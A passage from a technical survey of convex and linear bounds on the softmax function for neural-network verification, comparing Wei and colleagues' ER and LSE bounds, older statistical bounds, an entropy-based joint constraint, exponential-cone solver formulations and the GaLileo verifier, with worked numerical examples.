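which is 0.731 at the midpoint. Whichever bound puts less weight on the larger constant is the tighter one, so a comparison of the weights settles the matter.

The logarithm is concave, so between SE(l̃) and SE(ũ) it lies on or above its chord:

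LSE(x̃) ≥ w_ER·LSE(l̃) + (1 − w_ER)·LSE(ũ).

Subtracting both sides from LSE(ũ) and dividing by LSE(ũ) − LSE(l̃) turns the inequality into w ≤ w_ER. So p_1 ≤ U^LSE ≤ U^ER everywhere on the box, for any number of scores. Wei and colleagues give this proof.

We can also predict the size of the improvement. With s = SE(x̃), p_1 = 1/s. U^ER replaces 1/s with a straight line in s, and U^LSE replaces it with a straight line in log s. On a narrow interval, the gap between a curve and its chord is about half the second derivative times the product of the distances to the two ends. Let a and b be those distances measured in s.

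- In s, the second derivative of the curve is 2/s³, so the gap is about ab/s³.
- In log s, the second derivative is 1/s and the distances become a/s and b/s, so the gap is about ab/(2s³).

U^LSE therefore has half the error of U^ER on narrow boxes. The ratio also holds on the example box, which is not especially narrow. There, U^LSE is at most 0.048 above softmax, compared with 0.096 for U^ER. Wei and colleagues measured a factor of around 2 on random boxes, and it hardly changed with K.

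### The lower bound for two scores

A lower bound on p_1 has to be convex. The exponential is already convex, so only −LSE(x̃), which is concave, needs to be replaced by a convex lower bound.

With K = 2 there is only one difference, and −LSE(x̃) = −log(1 + e^{x̃_2}) is a concave function of one variable. Its chord lies on or below it. Let λ = (x̃_2 − l̃_2)/(ũ_2 − l̃_2) be the position of x̃_2 in its interval, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. The chord runs from log p̄_1 to log p̲_1 as λ goes from 0 to 1, and exponentiating it gives

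L^LSE2(x) = p̲_1^λ · p̄_1^{1−λ}.

This is a weighted geometric mean of the constant bounds. It is convex because it is the exponential of an affine function.

L^ER is the harmonic mean of the same two constants with the same weights. For K = 2, its denominator C(x̃) is affine in x̃_2 and rises from 1/p̄_1 to 1/p̲_1, so it equals λ/p̲_1 + (1 − λ)/p̄_1, and L^ER is the reciprocal of that. A weighted harmonic mean of positive numbers never exceeds their geometric mean with the same weights. This again follows from the concavity of the logarithm, which makes the log of an average at least the average of the logs. Therefore L^ER ≤ L^LSE2 ≤ p_1.

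Wei and colleagues state the inequality between the two lower bounds correctly in their theorem, but the last line of the published proof reverses it.

Removing x_3 from the example leaves one difference in [−2, 0], with p̲_1 = 0.5 and p̄_1 = 0.881. At the midpoint, p_1 is 0.731, while the geometric mean of the two bounds is 0.664 and their harmonic mean is 0.638.

### The lower bound for three or more scores

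With more scores, −LSE(x̃) is a concave function of several variables, so a single chord cannot bound it over the whole box. The tightest convex function below it interpolates its values at the corners of the box, and a box of K scores has 2^K corners. Wei and colleagues avoid using the corners by bounding each exponential separately with a chord in one variable.

Because adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to LSE, −LSE(x̃) = x_1 − LSE(x), so only LSE(x) needs an upper bound. Write c_j(x_j) for the chord of e^{x_j} on the interval [l_j, u_j]. Each chord lies on or above its exponential, and replacing every exponential in the sum gives

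L^LSE(x) = e^{x_1} / (c_1(x_1) + … + c_K(x_K)).

The logarithm of L^LSE is x_1 minus the logarithm of an affine function. This is convex because the negative logarithm of an affine function is convex and adding x_1 preserves convexity. The exponential of a convex function is also convex, so L^LSE is a convex lower bound on p_1.

At the midpoint of the example, the chord over [0.5, 1.5] equals 3.065 and each chord over [−0.5, 0.5] equals 1.128. The bound is therefore 2.718/5.320 = 0.511, which is closer to the true value of 0.576 than L^ER = 0.468.

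L^LSE is the first form of softmax with the exponentials in the denominator replaced by their chords. Its numerator and denominator use the same x_1, which avoids the looseness of bounding the two separately.

L^LSE is also exact at every corner of the score box, since a chord meets its curve at both ends. L^ER is exact at only two of the example's eight corners, because at least one difference is strictly inside its interval at the other six.

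### Subtracting the largest score

L^LSE uses K chords, including one for x_1. L^ER uses only K − 1, because the first term of its sum is the constant 1. But the chords in L^ER run over the differences, whose intervals are as wide as two score intervals combined, so their relative error is about four times as large.

Since softmax depends only on differences, any score can play the part of the reference whose term becomes 1. L^ER uses x_1. Wei and colleagues' second lower bound uses the score with the largest midpoint (l_j + u_j)/2. Let j* be its index, let ẋ_j = x_j − x_{j*} be the differences from it, and let ċ_j be the chord of e^{ẋ_j} on the interval of ẋ_j. Then

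L^LSE*(x) = e^{ẋ_1} / (1 + Σ_{j≠j*} ċ_j(ẋ_j)).

L^LSE* is a convex lower bound by the same argument as for L^LSE. Differences from the largest score tend to be negative, and the exponential is flatter for negative inputs, so its chord stays close to the curve. When x_1 has the largest midpoint, the numerator is 1 and the bound is identical to L^ER, as in the worked example, where L^LSE* is 0.468 at the midpoint.

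### When each lower bound is tighter

A short calculation at the midpoint of the box shows which bound to prefer. Suppose that every score is known to within ±δ and that the intervals for the differences come from the score intervals. At the middle of an interval of half-width δ, the chord of the exponential exceeds the curve by the factor cosh δ = (e^δ + e^{−δ})/2. Let p_1 and p_max be the first output and the largest output at the midpoint. Then

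L^LSE = p_1 / cosh δ and L^LSE* = p_1 / (p_max + (1 − p_max)·cosh 2δ).

L^ER is L^LSE* with p_1 in place of p_max, so it is never tighter than L^LSE* at the midpoint.

L^LSE loses the factor cosh δ whatever the probabilities are. In L^LSE* the reference term has no chord error, so the loss affects only the remaining share of the sum, 1 − p_max. The loss on that share is larger, because cosh 2δ − 1 is about four times cosh δ − 1 when δ is small. The two bounds break even when the remaining share is a quarter, that is, when p_max = 0.75. For larger δ the threshold is

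p_max = 1 − 1/(2·(1 + cosh δ)),

which is 0.765 for δ = 0.5, 0.803 for δ = 1 and 0.895 for δ = 2. L^LSE is better below the threshold and L^LSE* above it. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues saw on random boxes with δ = 1, where L^LSE was better as long as the largest output averaged less than about 0.8 and L^LSE* was better from about 0.9.

The table also includes a second box with the same widths as the example but centred at (3, 0, 0), so that one output dominates.

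| Midpoint of the box | Output | True value | L^ER | L^LSE | L^LSE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | p_1 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.511 | 0.468 |
| (1, 0, 0) | p_2 | 0.212 | 0.148 | 0.188 | 0.172 |
| (3, 0, 0) | p_1 | 0.909 | 0.867 | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| (3, 0, 0) | p_2 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.043 |

L^LSE* improves on L^ER most for the small outputs of a confident softmax. For p_2 in the second box, L^ER uses x_2 as its reference, and the difference x_1 − x_2 lies in [2, 4], where the exponential is steep.

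L^ER is sometimes tighter than L^LSE. At the midpoint of the second box in the table, L^LSE gives 0.807 for p_1 and L^ER gives 0.867. L^LSE* can also fall below L^ER, though not at the midpoint. On the example box, p_2 reaches its largest value, 0.422, at the scores (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). L^ER is exact there because both of its differences are at the lower ends of their intervals. L^LSE* gives 0.389 because it takes x_1 as its reference, and the difference x_3 − x_1 = −1 is in the middle of [−2, 0], where the chord error is large.

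Both new bounds can be looser than the constant bound given by the output's minimum over the box, but L^ER never is. At (1.5, −0.5, 0.5), where p_2 takes its smallest value of 0.090, L^LSE* is 0.079. On the second box, p_1 is at least 0.787, but L^LSE for p_1 is 0.774 at (3, 0.5, 0.5).

Tighter intervals for the differences improve L^ER and L^LSE* but not L^LSE, which uses only the intervals of the scores. If an earlier pass proves that both differences in the example are below −0.3, L^ER at the midpoint rises from 0.468 to 0.504, while L^LSE stays at 0.511.

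The choice of lower bound matters little when a verifier uses a convex solver, because the verifier can impose all the lower bounds as separate constraints, though this makes the problem larger. A verifier that propagates planes has to pick one. Wei and colleagues leave open whether the LSE approach can produce a lower bound that is provably tighter than L^ER for K > 2, or one that changes smoothly from L^LSE to L^LSE*.

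### A third variant

Wei and colleagues' appendix tries to carry the geometric mean over to more than two scores. The idea is to treat all the competing scores as one, through

log p_1 = −log(1 + e^v), with v = LSE(x_2, …, x_K) − x_1.

The right-hand side is a concave function of the single number v, so a chord between the smallest and largest values of v gives a lower bound, exactly as for K = 2. The trouble is that this chord slopes downwards and v is a convex function of the scores. A negative multiple of a convex function is concave, which is the wrong curvature again. To repair it, Wei and colleagues replace the exponentials inside v with their chords. The result is

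L^LSE′(x) = p̲_1^μ · p̄_1^{1−μ}, with μ = (log(c_2(x_2) + … + c_K(x_K)) − x_1 − v̲) / (v̄ − v̲),

where v̲ = LSE(l_2, …, l_K) − u_1 and v̄ = LSE(u_2, …, u_K) − l_1 are the extreme values of v.

At the midpoint in the example, μ is 0.560 and the bound is 0.486, which is better than L^ER but worse than L^LSE. The variant has two sources of error, the chord in v and the chords of the exponentials. Wei and colleagues left it out of the main paper because their tests found no regime in which it beat the larger of L^LSE and L^LSE*.

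### Why the older bounds from statistics do not serve

Statisticians had been bounding the same function for decades, for a different purpose. To fit a classifier, they maximise log p_1 over the model's parameters, where class 1 is the observed class. When log p_1 is awkward to work with, they maximise a simpler lower bound on it, ideally a concave one. A verifier minimises p_1 instead, so it needs a convex lower bound. Wei and colleagues note that the earlier bounds lack the curvature that verification needs. The bounds are otherwise sound, and some are tight.

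The oldest of these bounds is quadratic. *Multinomial Logistic Regression Algorithm* (Böhning, 1992) uses the fact that the matrix of second derivatives of LSE never exceeds a fixed matrix. For K scores, written as K − 1 differences, that matrix is ½·(I − 11ᵀ/K), where I is the identity and 11ᵀ is the matrix of ones. Replacing the second derivatives of LSE with this matrix in a second-order expansion of log p_1 around any point therefore gives a lower bound everywhere. The bound was attractive because it saved computation. With 6 response categories and 10 input variables, the standard Newton method inverts a 50 × 50 matrix at every step, whereas Böhning's method inverts a 10 × 10 matrix only once.

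As a bound on p_1 itself, this is the exponential of a concave quadratic, which has the shape of a bell curve. In the table below, the expansion point is the midpoint of the example box, so the bound is exact at that point.

Another bound comes from Titsias (2016), in *One-vs-Each Approximation to Softmax for Scalable Estimation of Probabilities*. Multiplying out (1 + a)(1 + b) gives 1 + a + b plus the non-negative term ab, so for non-negative numbers the product is at least as large as one plus the sum. Applied to the denominator of the second form of softmax, this gives

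p_1 ≥ Π_{j≥2} σ(x_1 − x_j),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}) is the logistic sigmoid. Each factor is the probability of class 1 in a contest with only one other class. Titsias wanted to train models with very many classes, up to millions, without computing the full sum. The logarithm of the product splits into one term per competing class, and the training algorithm can sample a few of those terms at a time.

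| Scores | p_1 | Böhning | Titsias | L^LSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.787 | 0.745 | 0.776 | 0.787 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.576 | 0.534 | 0.511 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.333 | 0.319 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Average of the two corners | 0.560 | 0.532 | 0.513 | 0.560 |

The point (1, 0, 0) lies halfway between the two corners, so a convex function cannot be larger there than the average in the last row. Böhning's and Titsias's bounds both exceed that average, so neither is convex. Titsias's bound therefore cannot be used in a convex relaxation, even though it is closer to softmax at the midpoint than any of the convex lower bounds.

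The one-vs-each product also loosens quickly as K grows if the scores are close together. With K equal scores, softmax is 1/K and the product is 2^{−(K−1)}. For K = 16, softmax is 0.0625 and the product is about 0.00003.

Guillaume Bouchard's bound, from 2007, applies the same multiplication to all K exponentials after subtracting a free parameter α from every score. Titsias restates it as

LSE(x) ≤ α + Σ_j log(1 + e^{x_j − α}).

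The user chooses α to minimize the right-hand side. At the midpoint of the example, the best choice, α ≈ 1.06, gives p_1 ≥ 0.268, less than half the true value. Part of the loss comes from the term for x_1, which Titsias's product omits. If α = x_1, this term makes Bouchard's bound exactly half of Titsias's. The right-hand side is convex in the scores, so the lower bound on log p_1 is concave. For a fixed α, the bound on p_1 contains the factor σ(x_1 − α), which is concave where x_1 > α.

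Bouchard wanted to average LSE over a Gaussian distribution of scores, but this integral has no closed form. His method therefore has a second step, which replaces each log(1 + e^t) with a quadratic whose average is easy to compute. *Multi-class Seismic Building Damage Assessment from InSAR Imagery* (2025) uses both steps in a model that estimates earthquake damage from satellite radar images.

These quadratic bounds can be loose even for averages. Knowles and Minka compared several approximations of the average of LSE on 100 random Gaussian distributions in *Non-conjugate Variational Message Passing for Multinomial and Binary Regression*. Böhning's bound was very loose under all the conditions they tried. Bouchard's quadratic bound did best when the variance was high, and its error grew with the number of classes. Knowles and Minka's own "tilted" bound was much tighter, but it bounds only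 the average over a Gaussian, not LSE at any particular set of scores.

The one-vs-each bound can be made convex by applying the geometric-mean bound for K = 2 to each factor σ(x_1 − x_j), which is a softmax over two scores. The product of the K − 1 geometric means is the exponential of an affine function and therefore convex. At the midpoint of the example, this lowers the bound from 0.534 to 0.440, which is below the 0.468 of L^ER.

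## Bounds from entropy and convex duality

The ER and LSE bounds enclose one output at a time. Another approach starts from an optimisation problem whose solution is the whole vector (p_1, …, p_K) and gives a single convex constraint on all the outputs together. On the example box, this constraint is much looser than the LSE bounds, so it can supplement them but not replace them.

### Log-sum-exp as a maximum

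The Shannon entropy of a probability vector p is H(p) = −Σ p_j log p_j, where 0·log 0 counts as 0. It is 0 when one entry of p equals 1, and it reaches its largest value, log K, when all entries are equal. Entropy and LSE are related by

LSE(x) = max_p [x·p + H(p)],

where x·p stands for Σ x_j p_j and the maximum runs over all probability vectors with K entries. The only vector that attains the maximum is softmax(x), as Gao and Pavel (2017), in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function*, show from the optimality conditions. Without the entropy term, the best p would put all its weight on the largest score. The entropy term rewards spreading the weight.

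Terminology differs between fields. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives the same formula but calls LSE itself "softmax", a usage that Gao and Pavel warn about.

The proof takes a few lines. Let s = softmax(x). Then log s_j = x_j − LSE(x), so x_j = LSE(x) + log s_j. Substituting this into x·p + H(p), and using the fact that the entries of p add up to 1, gives

x·p + H(p) = LSE(x) − Σ p_j log(p_j / s_j).

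The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ s), a standard measure of how far p is from s. Since log t ≤ t − 1, the negative of this sum is at most Σ (s_j − p_j), taken over the entries where p_j is positive, and that is at most 0. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is 0 only when p = s. This proves the formula, and rearranging the equation gives an identity that holds for every score vector and every probability vector:

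LSE(x) − H(p) − x·p = KL(p ‖ softmax(x)).

If p puts all its weight on class k, the entropy is 0 and the left-hand side is the usual cross-entropy loss, −log of the softmax output for class k. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (Blondel, Martins and Niculae, 2019) generalises this to a family of training losses by replacing −H with other functions. Using half the squared length of p instead of −H makes the maximiser sparsemax rather than softmax. Sparsemax is piecewise linear and can give low-scoring classes a probability of exactly zero. Ataei notes that mixed-integer programming finds the exact worst case for attention layers that use sparsemax.

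### Every probability vector gives a plane below LSE

Because LSE(x) is the maximum over all p, any single p gives a lower bound:

LSE(x) ≥ x·p + H(p).

For a fixed p, the right-hand side is affine in the scores. Gao and Pavel obtain the same bound from the Fenchel–Young inequality, f(p) + f*(x) ≥ x·p, where f is a convex function and f*(x) = max_p [x·p − f(p)] is its convex conjugate. When f is negative entropy, f* is LSE.

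If every entry of p is positive, the plane is tangent to LSE at the scores x_j = log p_j, where softmax returns p, and at every shift of them by a constant. Every tangent plane arises in this way, because the gradient of LSE at any point is the softmax vector there. A vector with a zero entry also gives a sound plane, but it never touches LSE. For example, p = (1, 0, 0) gives LSE(x) ≥ x_1.

In the worked example, softmax at the midpoint is p = (0.576, 0.212, 0.212), with entropy 0.975. The plane is

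LSE(x) ≥ 0.576·x_1 + 0.212·x_2 + 0.212·x_3 + 0.975.

At the midpoint both sides equal 1.551. At the corner (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) the plane gives 1.628 and the true value is 1.740. The difference of 0.112 is the divergence between the softmax vectors at the two points, as the identity requires.

### One constraint for all outputs

The Fenchel–Young inequality, LSE(x) − H(p) ≥ x·p, holds for every x and p. The reverse inequality,

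LSE(x) − H(p) ≤ x·p,

says that the divergence is at most 0, so it holds only when p = softmax(x). This one inequality therefore describes all K outputs exactly.

The left-hand side has the right curvature for a convex solver. LSE is convex, and −H is convex because t·log t is. The right-hand side does not, because it is a sum of products of two variables. To make the constraint convex, we can replace each product x_j·p_j with the two upper planes from the product step of Shi and colleagues, taking x_j in [l_j, u_j] and p_j between its constant bounds p̲_j and p̄_j. Let m_j be the smaller of the two at each point:

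m_j = min{ u_j·p_j + p̲_j·x_j − u_j·p̲_j,  l_j·p_j + p̄_j·x_j − l_j·p̄_j }.

The joint entropy constraint is then

LSE(x) − H(p) ≤ m_1 + … + m_K.

This constraint is a derivation from the identity above, not a bound taken from a published verifier.

- The constraint is sound. Take any x in the box and let p = softmax(x). Then LSE(x) − H(p) = x·p, and each p_j lies between its constant bounds, so x_j·p_j ≤ m_j for every j. The true outputs always satisfy the constraint.
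- The constraint is convex. Each m_j is a minimum of two affine functions and hence concave, so LSE(x) − H(p) − Σ m_j is a convex function of x and p together. The points where a convex function is at most 0 form a convex set.

Published verifiers have handled softmax in other ways. To prove that a weighted sum of the output probabilities stays below a threshold, Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, multiplied the inequality by the positive softmax denominator, which left a weighted sum of exponentials. They then used each exponential as its own lower bound and its chord as the upper bound. Ataei's conic relaxation uses the same bounds. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, apply duality to the network's layers, not to softmax and entropy.

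### How loose the joint constraint is

Subtracting x·p from both sides and applying the identity shows what the constraint allows:

KL(p ‖ softmax(x)) ≤ Σ_j min{ (u_j − x_j)(p_j − p̲_j),  (x_j − l_j)(p̄_j − p_j) }.

The right-hand side is the error of the product over-estimates. At the midpoint of the example box, with p equal to the true softmax vector, it is 0.105 for the first output and 0.061 for each of the other two, or 0.227 in total. This is large compared with the divergence of 0.112 produced by moving from the midpoint to the corner (1.5, −0.5, −0.5).

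Writing the scores as differences from x_1 removes one product, because x̃_1 = 0, but it doubles the width of the other intervals. The error rises slightly, to 0.244.

The table shows the range that each method leaves for p_1 at the scores (1, 0, 0), where the true value is 0.576. The range for the joint constraint also uses the constant bounds and the sum-to-one constraint. The second row repeats the calculation for a box half as wide around the same midpoint.

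| Scores known to within | Constant bounds | Joint entropy constraint | LSE bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0.333 to 0.787 | 0.349 to 0.743 | 0.511 to 0.622 |
| ±0.25 | 0.452 to 0.691 | 0.467 to 0.669 | 0.559 to 0.589 |

Halving the width of the box cuts the range from the LSE bounds to about a quarter of its width but only halves the range from the joint constraint. The joint constraint's range shrinks more slowly because the divergence is nearly flat around its minimum. When p is close to s, KL(p ‖ s) is about Σ (p_j − s_j)² / (2s_j), which is quadratic in the deviation p_j − s_j. The error of the products shrinks with the square of the box width, since both the score interval and the output interval narrow, so the deviation shrinks only in proportion to the width.

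The joint constraint does better at the corners of the score box, where each x_j equals l_j or u_j. One of the two products in each minimum is then 0, so the error vanishes and the constraint forces p to equal the softmax vector at all 2^K corners. However, the lower bounds L^LSE for all K outputs do the same when combined with the sum-to-one constraint. Each bound is exact at every corner, so the bounds sum to 1 there and no output can exceed its bound.

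Away from the corners, those K lower bounds usually do better than the joint constraint. At the midpoint of the example they require p_1 ≥ 0.511 and p_2, p_3 ≥ 0.188, which leaves a small triangle of probability vectors. The divergence from the true softmax vector is at most 0.022 in that triangle, while the joint constraint permits at least 0.179 at each vertex. The set it permits is convex, so it contains the whole triangle, and the joint constraint excludes nothing further.

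The joint constraint can exclude more vectors on a much wider box. Suppose three scores are each known only to lie in [−5, 5], and take the scores (0, 5, 5), where softmax gives (0.003, 0.498, 0.498). The ER and LSE bounds and the sum-to-one constraint all allow the vector (0.003, 0.590, 0.407). The joint constraint excludes it because its divergence of 0.017 exceeds the permitted 0.015. The gain is tiny, since the largest allowed value of p_2 at these scores falls only from 0.597 to 0.596.

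A verifier that accepts only linear constraints can use a weaker version. Fix a point c and let s = softmax(c). Replacing LSE and −H with their tangent planes at c and s turns the exact inequality into

(x − c)·(p − s) ≥ 0.

This condition means that softmax is a monotone map, which Gao and Pavel derive from the convexity of LSE. Expanding the bracket and replacing each x_j·p_j with m_j makes the condition linear. For c = (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) and x at the midpoint, the exact condition gives p_1 ≤ 0.787, which the constant bound already provides, and the over-estimates m_j loosen it further.

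Both versions are loose mainly because of the bound on Σ x_j·p_j. A verifier with a tighter bound on that sum could use it in place of Σ m_j, which would tighten the joint constraint.

### The exponential cone

A convex solver needs LSE and entropy in a form that it recognises. Modern conic solvers minimise a linear function subject to linear constraints and membership in a few standard convex sets called cones. MOSEK's *Exponential cone optimization*, a chapter of a solver company's modelling guide, defines the exponential cone as the set of triples (a, b, c) with

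a ≥ b·e^{c/b} and b > 0,

together with the limit points where b = 0, a ≥ 0 and c ≤ 0. It is a cone because multiplying a, b and c by the same positive number preserves the inequality.

Both functions reduce to this one set. For entropy, the condition h ≤ −p·log p is the same as requiring (1, p, h) to lie in the cone, since 1 ≥ p·e^{h/p} rearranges to h ≤ p·log(1/p). For LSE, the condition t ≥ LSE(x) is the same as e^{x_1 − t} + … + e^{x_K − t} ≤ 1. The solver introduces one new variable v_j per exponential and requires

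v_1 + … + v_K ≤ 1, with (v_j, 1, x_j − t) in the cone for every j.

Entropy and LSE thus need K cones each, so the joint constraint on its own takes 2K. In a problem that already contains the LSE bounds, it can reuse their variable t ≥ LSE(x) and add only K cones for the entropy. The K upper bounds U^LSE can all share t, which takes K cones, because the LSE of the differences from x_k is LSE(x) − x_k. The K lower bounds L^LSE have a common denominator, so they need only one cone for its logarithm and one more per output. The LSE bounds therefore take 2K + 1 cones in total. In an attention head over 20 words, softmax runs once per word with K = 20, so adding the joint constraint raises the number of cones from 820 to 1,220.

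Modelling software does most of this rewriting automatically. According to YALMIP's *Exponential cone programming*, the software detects entropy, log-sum-exp and Kullback–Leibler terms and converts them for solvers with dedicated support (MOSEK, SCS and ECOS). Bhatia's *Modeling with cones* shows the same constructions in JuMP, a modelling package for Julia.

A solver may fail to converge even when the conic form is correct. Wei and colleagues wanted to pair L^ER with U^ER in their optimisation experiments, but they used U^LSE instead because SCS did not converge with U^ER.

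Even when a solver converges, the minimum it returns is approximate and can lie slightly above the true one. A sound verifier should therefore take its lower bound from the dual problem, a maximisation problem in which every point that satisfies the constraints gives a value no greater than the true minimum. Stopping early then only loosens the bound, provided that the verifier checks the dual constraints and recomputes the dual value with safe rounding. The method of Berrada and colleagues relies on the same property, since any choice of its dual variables gives a valid bound.

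## Linear bounds for verifiers that propagate planes

Linear bound propagation cannot use curved bounds such as L^LSE and U^LSE directly. For each lower or upper bound on a softmax output, a verifier can either take a tangent plane to one of the curved bounds or fit a plane to softmax itself. A bound's mean gap is its average distance from softmax over inputs spread evenly across the box. The average of an affine function over a box is its value at the midpoint, so among sound planes on the same side of softmax, the one closest to softmax at the midpoint has the smallest mean gap.

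### Tangent planes to the curved bounds

Any plane tangent to a convex lower bound or a concave upper bound is itself a sound bound on softmax. The plane that touches a function f at the point c is

f(c) + Σ_j (∂f/∂x_j)(c)·(x_j − c_j),

so the verifier needs only the value and the gradient of the curved bound at one point. Wei and colleagues give the gradients for all their bounds. Write s̃_j = (e^{ũ_j} − e^{l̃_j})/(ũ_j − l̃_j) for the slope of the chord over a score difference, s_j for the same slope over the score interval [l_j, u_j], and D for the denominator of L^LSE, which is the sum of the K chords. Let β = (p̄_1 − p̲_1)/(log p̄_1 − log p̲_1).

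| Bound | Slope in x_1 | Slope in x_j, j ≥ 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L^ER | (L^ER)²·Σ_{i≥2} s̃_i | −(L^ER)²·s̃_j |
| L^LSE | L^LSE·(1 − s_1/D) | −L^LSE·s_j/D |
| U^LSE | β·(1 − p_1) | −β·p_j |

The slopes of U^LSE are those of softmax itself multiplied by β/p_1. In the worked example β is 0.528, and at the midpoint (1, 0, 0) the factor is 0.917. The tangent planes there are

- for L^ER, 0.468 + 0.190·(x_1 − 1) − 0.095·(x_2 + x_3)
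- for L^LSE, 0.511 + 0.239·(x_1 − 1) − 0.100·(x_2 + x_3)
- for U^LSE, 0.622 + 0.224·(x_1 − 1) − 0.112·(x_2 + x_3)

At the corner (1.5, −0.5, −0.5), the last plane gives 0.846, while p_1 is 0.787. At (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), it gives 0.398, while p_1 is 0.333. U^LSE is exact at both corners, so the error there comes entirely from replacing it with a plane. At the first corner, the plane is looser than the constant bound p̄_1.

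Applying the LSE gradients also takes little computation. If later layers attach a weight w_k to each output k, and all K lower planes are tangent at the same point, the plane for output k has slope −L_k·s_j/D in every score j, plus L_k in its own score. The combined slope in x_j is therefore w_j·L_j − (Σ_k w_k·L_k)·s_j/D. The sum in parentheses is the same for every score, so the verifier can carry the weights back through softmax in about K operations, without building the K × K table of slopes. The U^LSE planes have the same structure. The slopes of L^ER use different chords for each output, so they do not allow this shortcut.

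### Why linearising once loses less

The older linear bounds, L^lin and U^lin, replace each curve in the chain with a line as soon as it appears, whereas a tangent to L^ER or U^ER introduces a line only after the whole chain has been composed. Wei and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older bounds to errors that accumulate when every step is linear.

This explanation fits the upper bound. The tangent plane to U^ER at the midpoint of the example is p̄_1 + p̲_1 − p̄_1·p̲_1·T(x̃), where T is the sum of tangents to the exponentials. U^lin uses the same T but has 1 in place of p̄_1 = 0.787, which accounts for the whole gap between 0.665 and 0.755 at the midpoint. The error in the first step widens the interval on which the second step's line has to be sound.

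L^lin is a tangent plane to L^ER, because C(x̃) is affine, so composing linear steps does not in itself loosen the lower bound. However, L^lin touches L^ER in a less useful place. In the example, they touch where, for instance, both score differences are −1.47. At the midpoint, where both differences are −1, L^lin gives 0.443, while the tangent taken there gives 0.468.

### Where to touch the curve

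Wei and colleagues take the tangent plane to each curved bound at the midpoint of the box. This plane has the smallest mean gap of any tangent to the same bound, because a plane's average over the box is its value at the midpoint, and no tangent to a convex bound can rise above the bound there.

How much tightness is lost by replacing a curved bound with a tangent plane depends on the size of the output probability and whether the bound is upper or lower. On random boxes with scores known to within ±1, Wei and colleagues found that tangents lost little tightness for lower bounds on large probabilities and upper bounds on small ones. For upper bounds on large probabilities and lower bounds on small ones, the tangents' mean gap was always at least about 0.3 times that of the constant bound, while the curved bounds' mean gap fell much lower.

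A short calculation explains the 0.3. When p_1 is small and one competitor x_2 dominates, p_1 is close to e^{x_1 − x_2}, which is convex. No plane below a convex function can exceed it at the midpoint, so the mean gap of any lower plane is at least the function's average minus its midpoint value. With both scores uniform within ±1, the average of e^{x_1 − x_2} is (sinh 1)² = 1.381 times its midpoint value, and its minimum is e^{−2} = 0.135 times that value. The mean gap of the best plane, divided by that of the constant, is therefore

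(1.381 − 1) / (1.381 − 0.135) = 0.31.

When p_1 is large, 1 − p_1 is close to a sum of such exponentials, and the calculation gives the same ratio for an upper bound on p_1. The limit applies to every plane, so getting below it requires a smaller box or more than one plane.

### GaLileo: fitting planes to softmax in one step

GaLileo, the verifier of Zhang and colleagues, treats p_1 as one function of K variables instead of decomposing softmax. It relies on the fact that p_1 increases in x_1 and decreases in every other score. The construction has three steps.

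1. Flip the sign of x_2, …, x_K, so that p_1 increases in every input. Its smallest value on the box is then at the lower corner, where every input is at its lower end, and its largest value is at the upper corner.
2. For each input, compute two candidate slopes for the lower plane. One is the derivative of p_1 at the lower corner. The other is the slope of the chord from the lower to the upper end of that input, with all the other inputs held at their lower ends. Keep the smaller of the two. For the upper plane, do the same from the upper corner.
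3. Choose the offsets so that the lower plane equals p_1 at the lower corner and the upper plane equals p_1 at the upper corner.

In the example, the lower corner is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) in the original scores. For x_1 the derivative is 0.222 and the chord slope is 0.243, so the lower plane uses 0.222. For x_2 and x_3 the derivative has size 0.111 and the chord 0.089, so it uses 0.089. For the upper plane, the derivative is the smaller candidate in every input. The planes are

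0.333 + 0.222·(x_1 − 0.5) + 0.089·(1 − x_2 − x_3) ≤ p_1 ≤ 0.787 − 0.168·(1.5 − x_1) − 0.084·(1 + x_2 + x_3).

Both GaLileo planes are sound on this box. Their midpoint values are 0.533 and 0.619, compared with 0.511 and 0.622 for the tangents to L^LSE and U^LSE.

Each input needs one comparison per plane, so Zhang and colleagues count 2K cases instead of 3^K. Each chord slope changes only one term in the sum of exponentials, so the work is proportional to K for one output and to K², the number of slopes, for a whole softmax. Zhang and colleagues timed verification of three-layer transformers on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, using sentences of 9 to 32 words. The average time per word was 5.6 to 6.0 seconds in every length range, about the same as for the 2020 verifier of Shi and colleagues.

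### GaLileo's printed formulas can give an unsound bound

The printed formulas are not sound on every box. Take K = 2, with x_1 in [0, 1] and x_2 in [−1, 0]. At the lower corner (0, 0), p_1 is 0.5 and the derivative in each input is 0.25. The chord slope is 0.231 for each input, so GaLileo's lower plane is

0.5 + 0.231·x_1 − 0.231·x_2.

At (1, −1) this plane gives 0.962, but p_1 is 0.881, so it is not a valid lower bound. On the mirrored box, with x_1 in [−1, 0] and x_2 in [0, 1], the upper plane fails too. It gives 0.038 at (−1, 1), where p_1 is 0.119.

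This happens because the scores interact. Raising x_1 from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to p_1 when x_2 is 0 but only 0.150 when x_2 is −1, because softmax flattens as p_1 approaches 1. The construction measures each input's gain with the others at their lower ends, then adds the gains.

The published proof makes this mistake in its second lemma. Integrating the derivative along one input gives the change in p_1 as that input goes from its lower end to its current value, with the other inputs fixed. The proof instead subtracts the value of p_1 at the lower corner of the whole box, which is the correct value only when the other inputs are already at their lower ends.

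The more general formula in the same paper, which uses the smallest derivative along each edge instead of the chord, also fails on this box, where it gives 0.893 at (1, −1).

The certified radii that Zhang and colleagues report are proven only if their software used sound offsets, which the printed formulas do not guarantee. The method is easy to repair by changing the offset and keeping the slopes.

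### Any slope is sound with the right offset

For any vector of slopes a, the plane a·x + b is a sound lower bound on p_1 if b is at most the minimum of p_1 − a·x over the box. It is a sound upper bound if b is at least the maximum. The tightest offsets for given slopes are therefore

b_L = min over the box of (p_1 − a·x) and b_U = max over the box of (p_1 − a·x).

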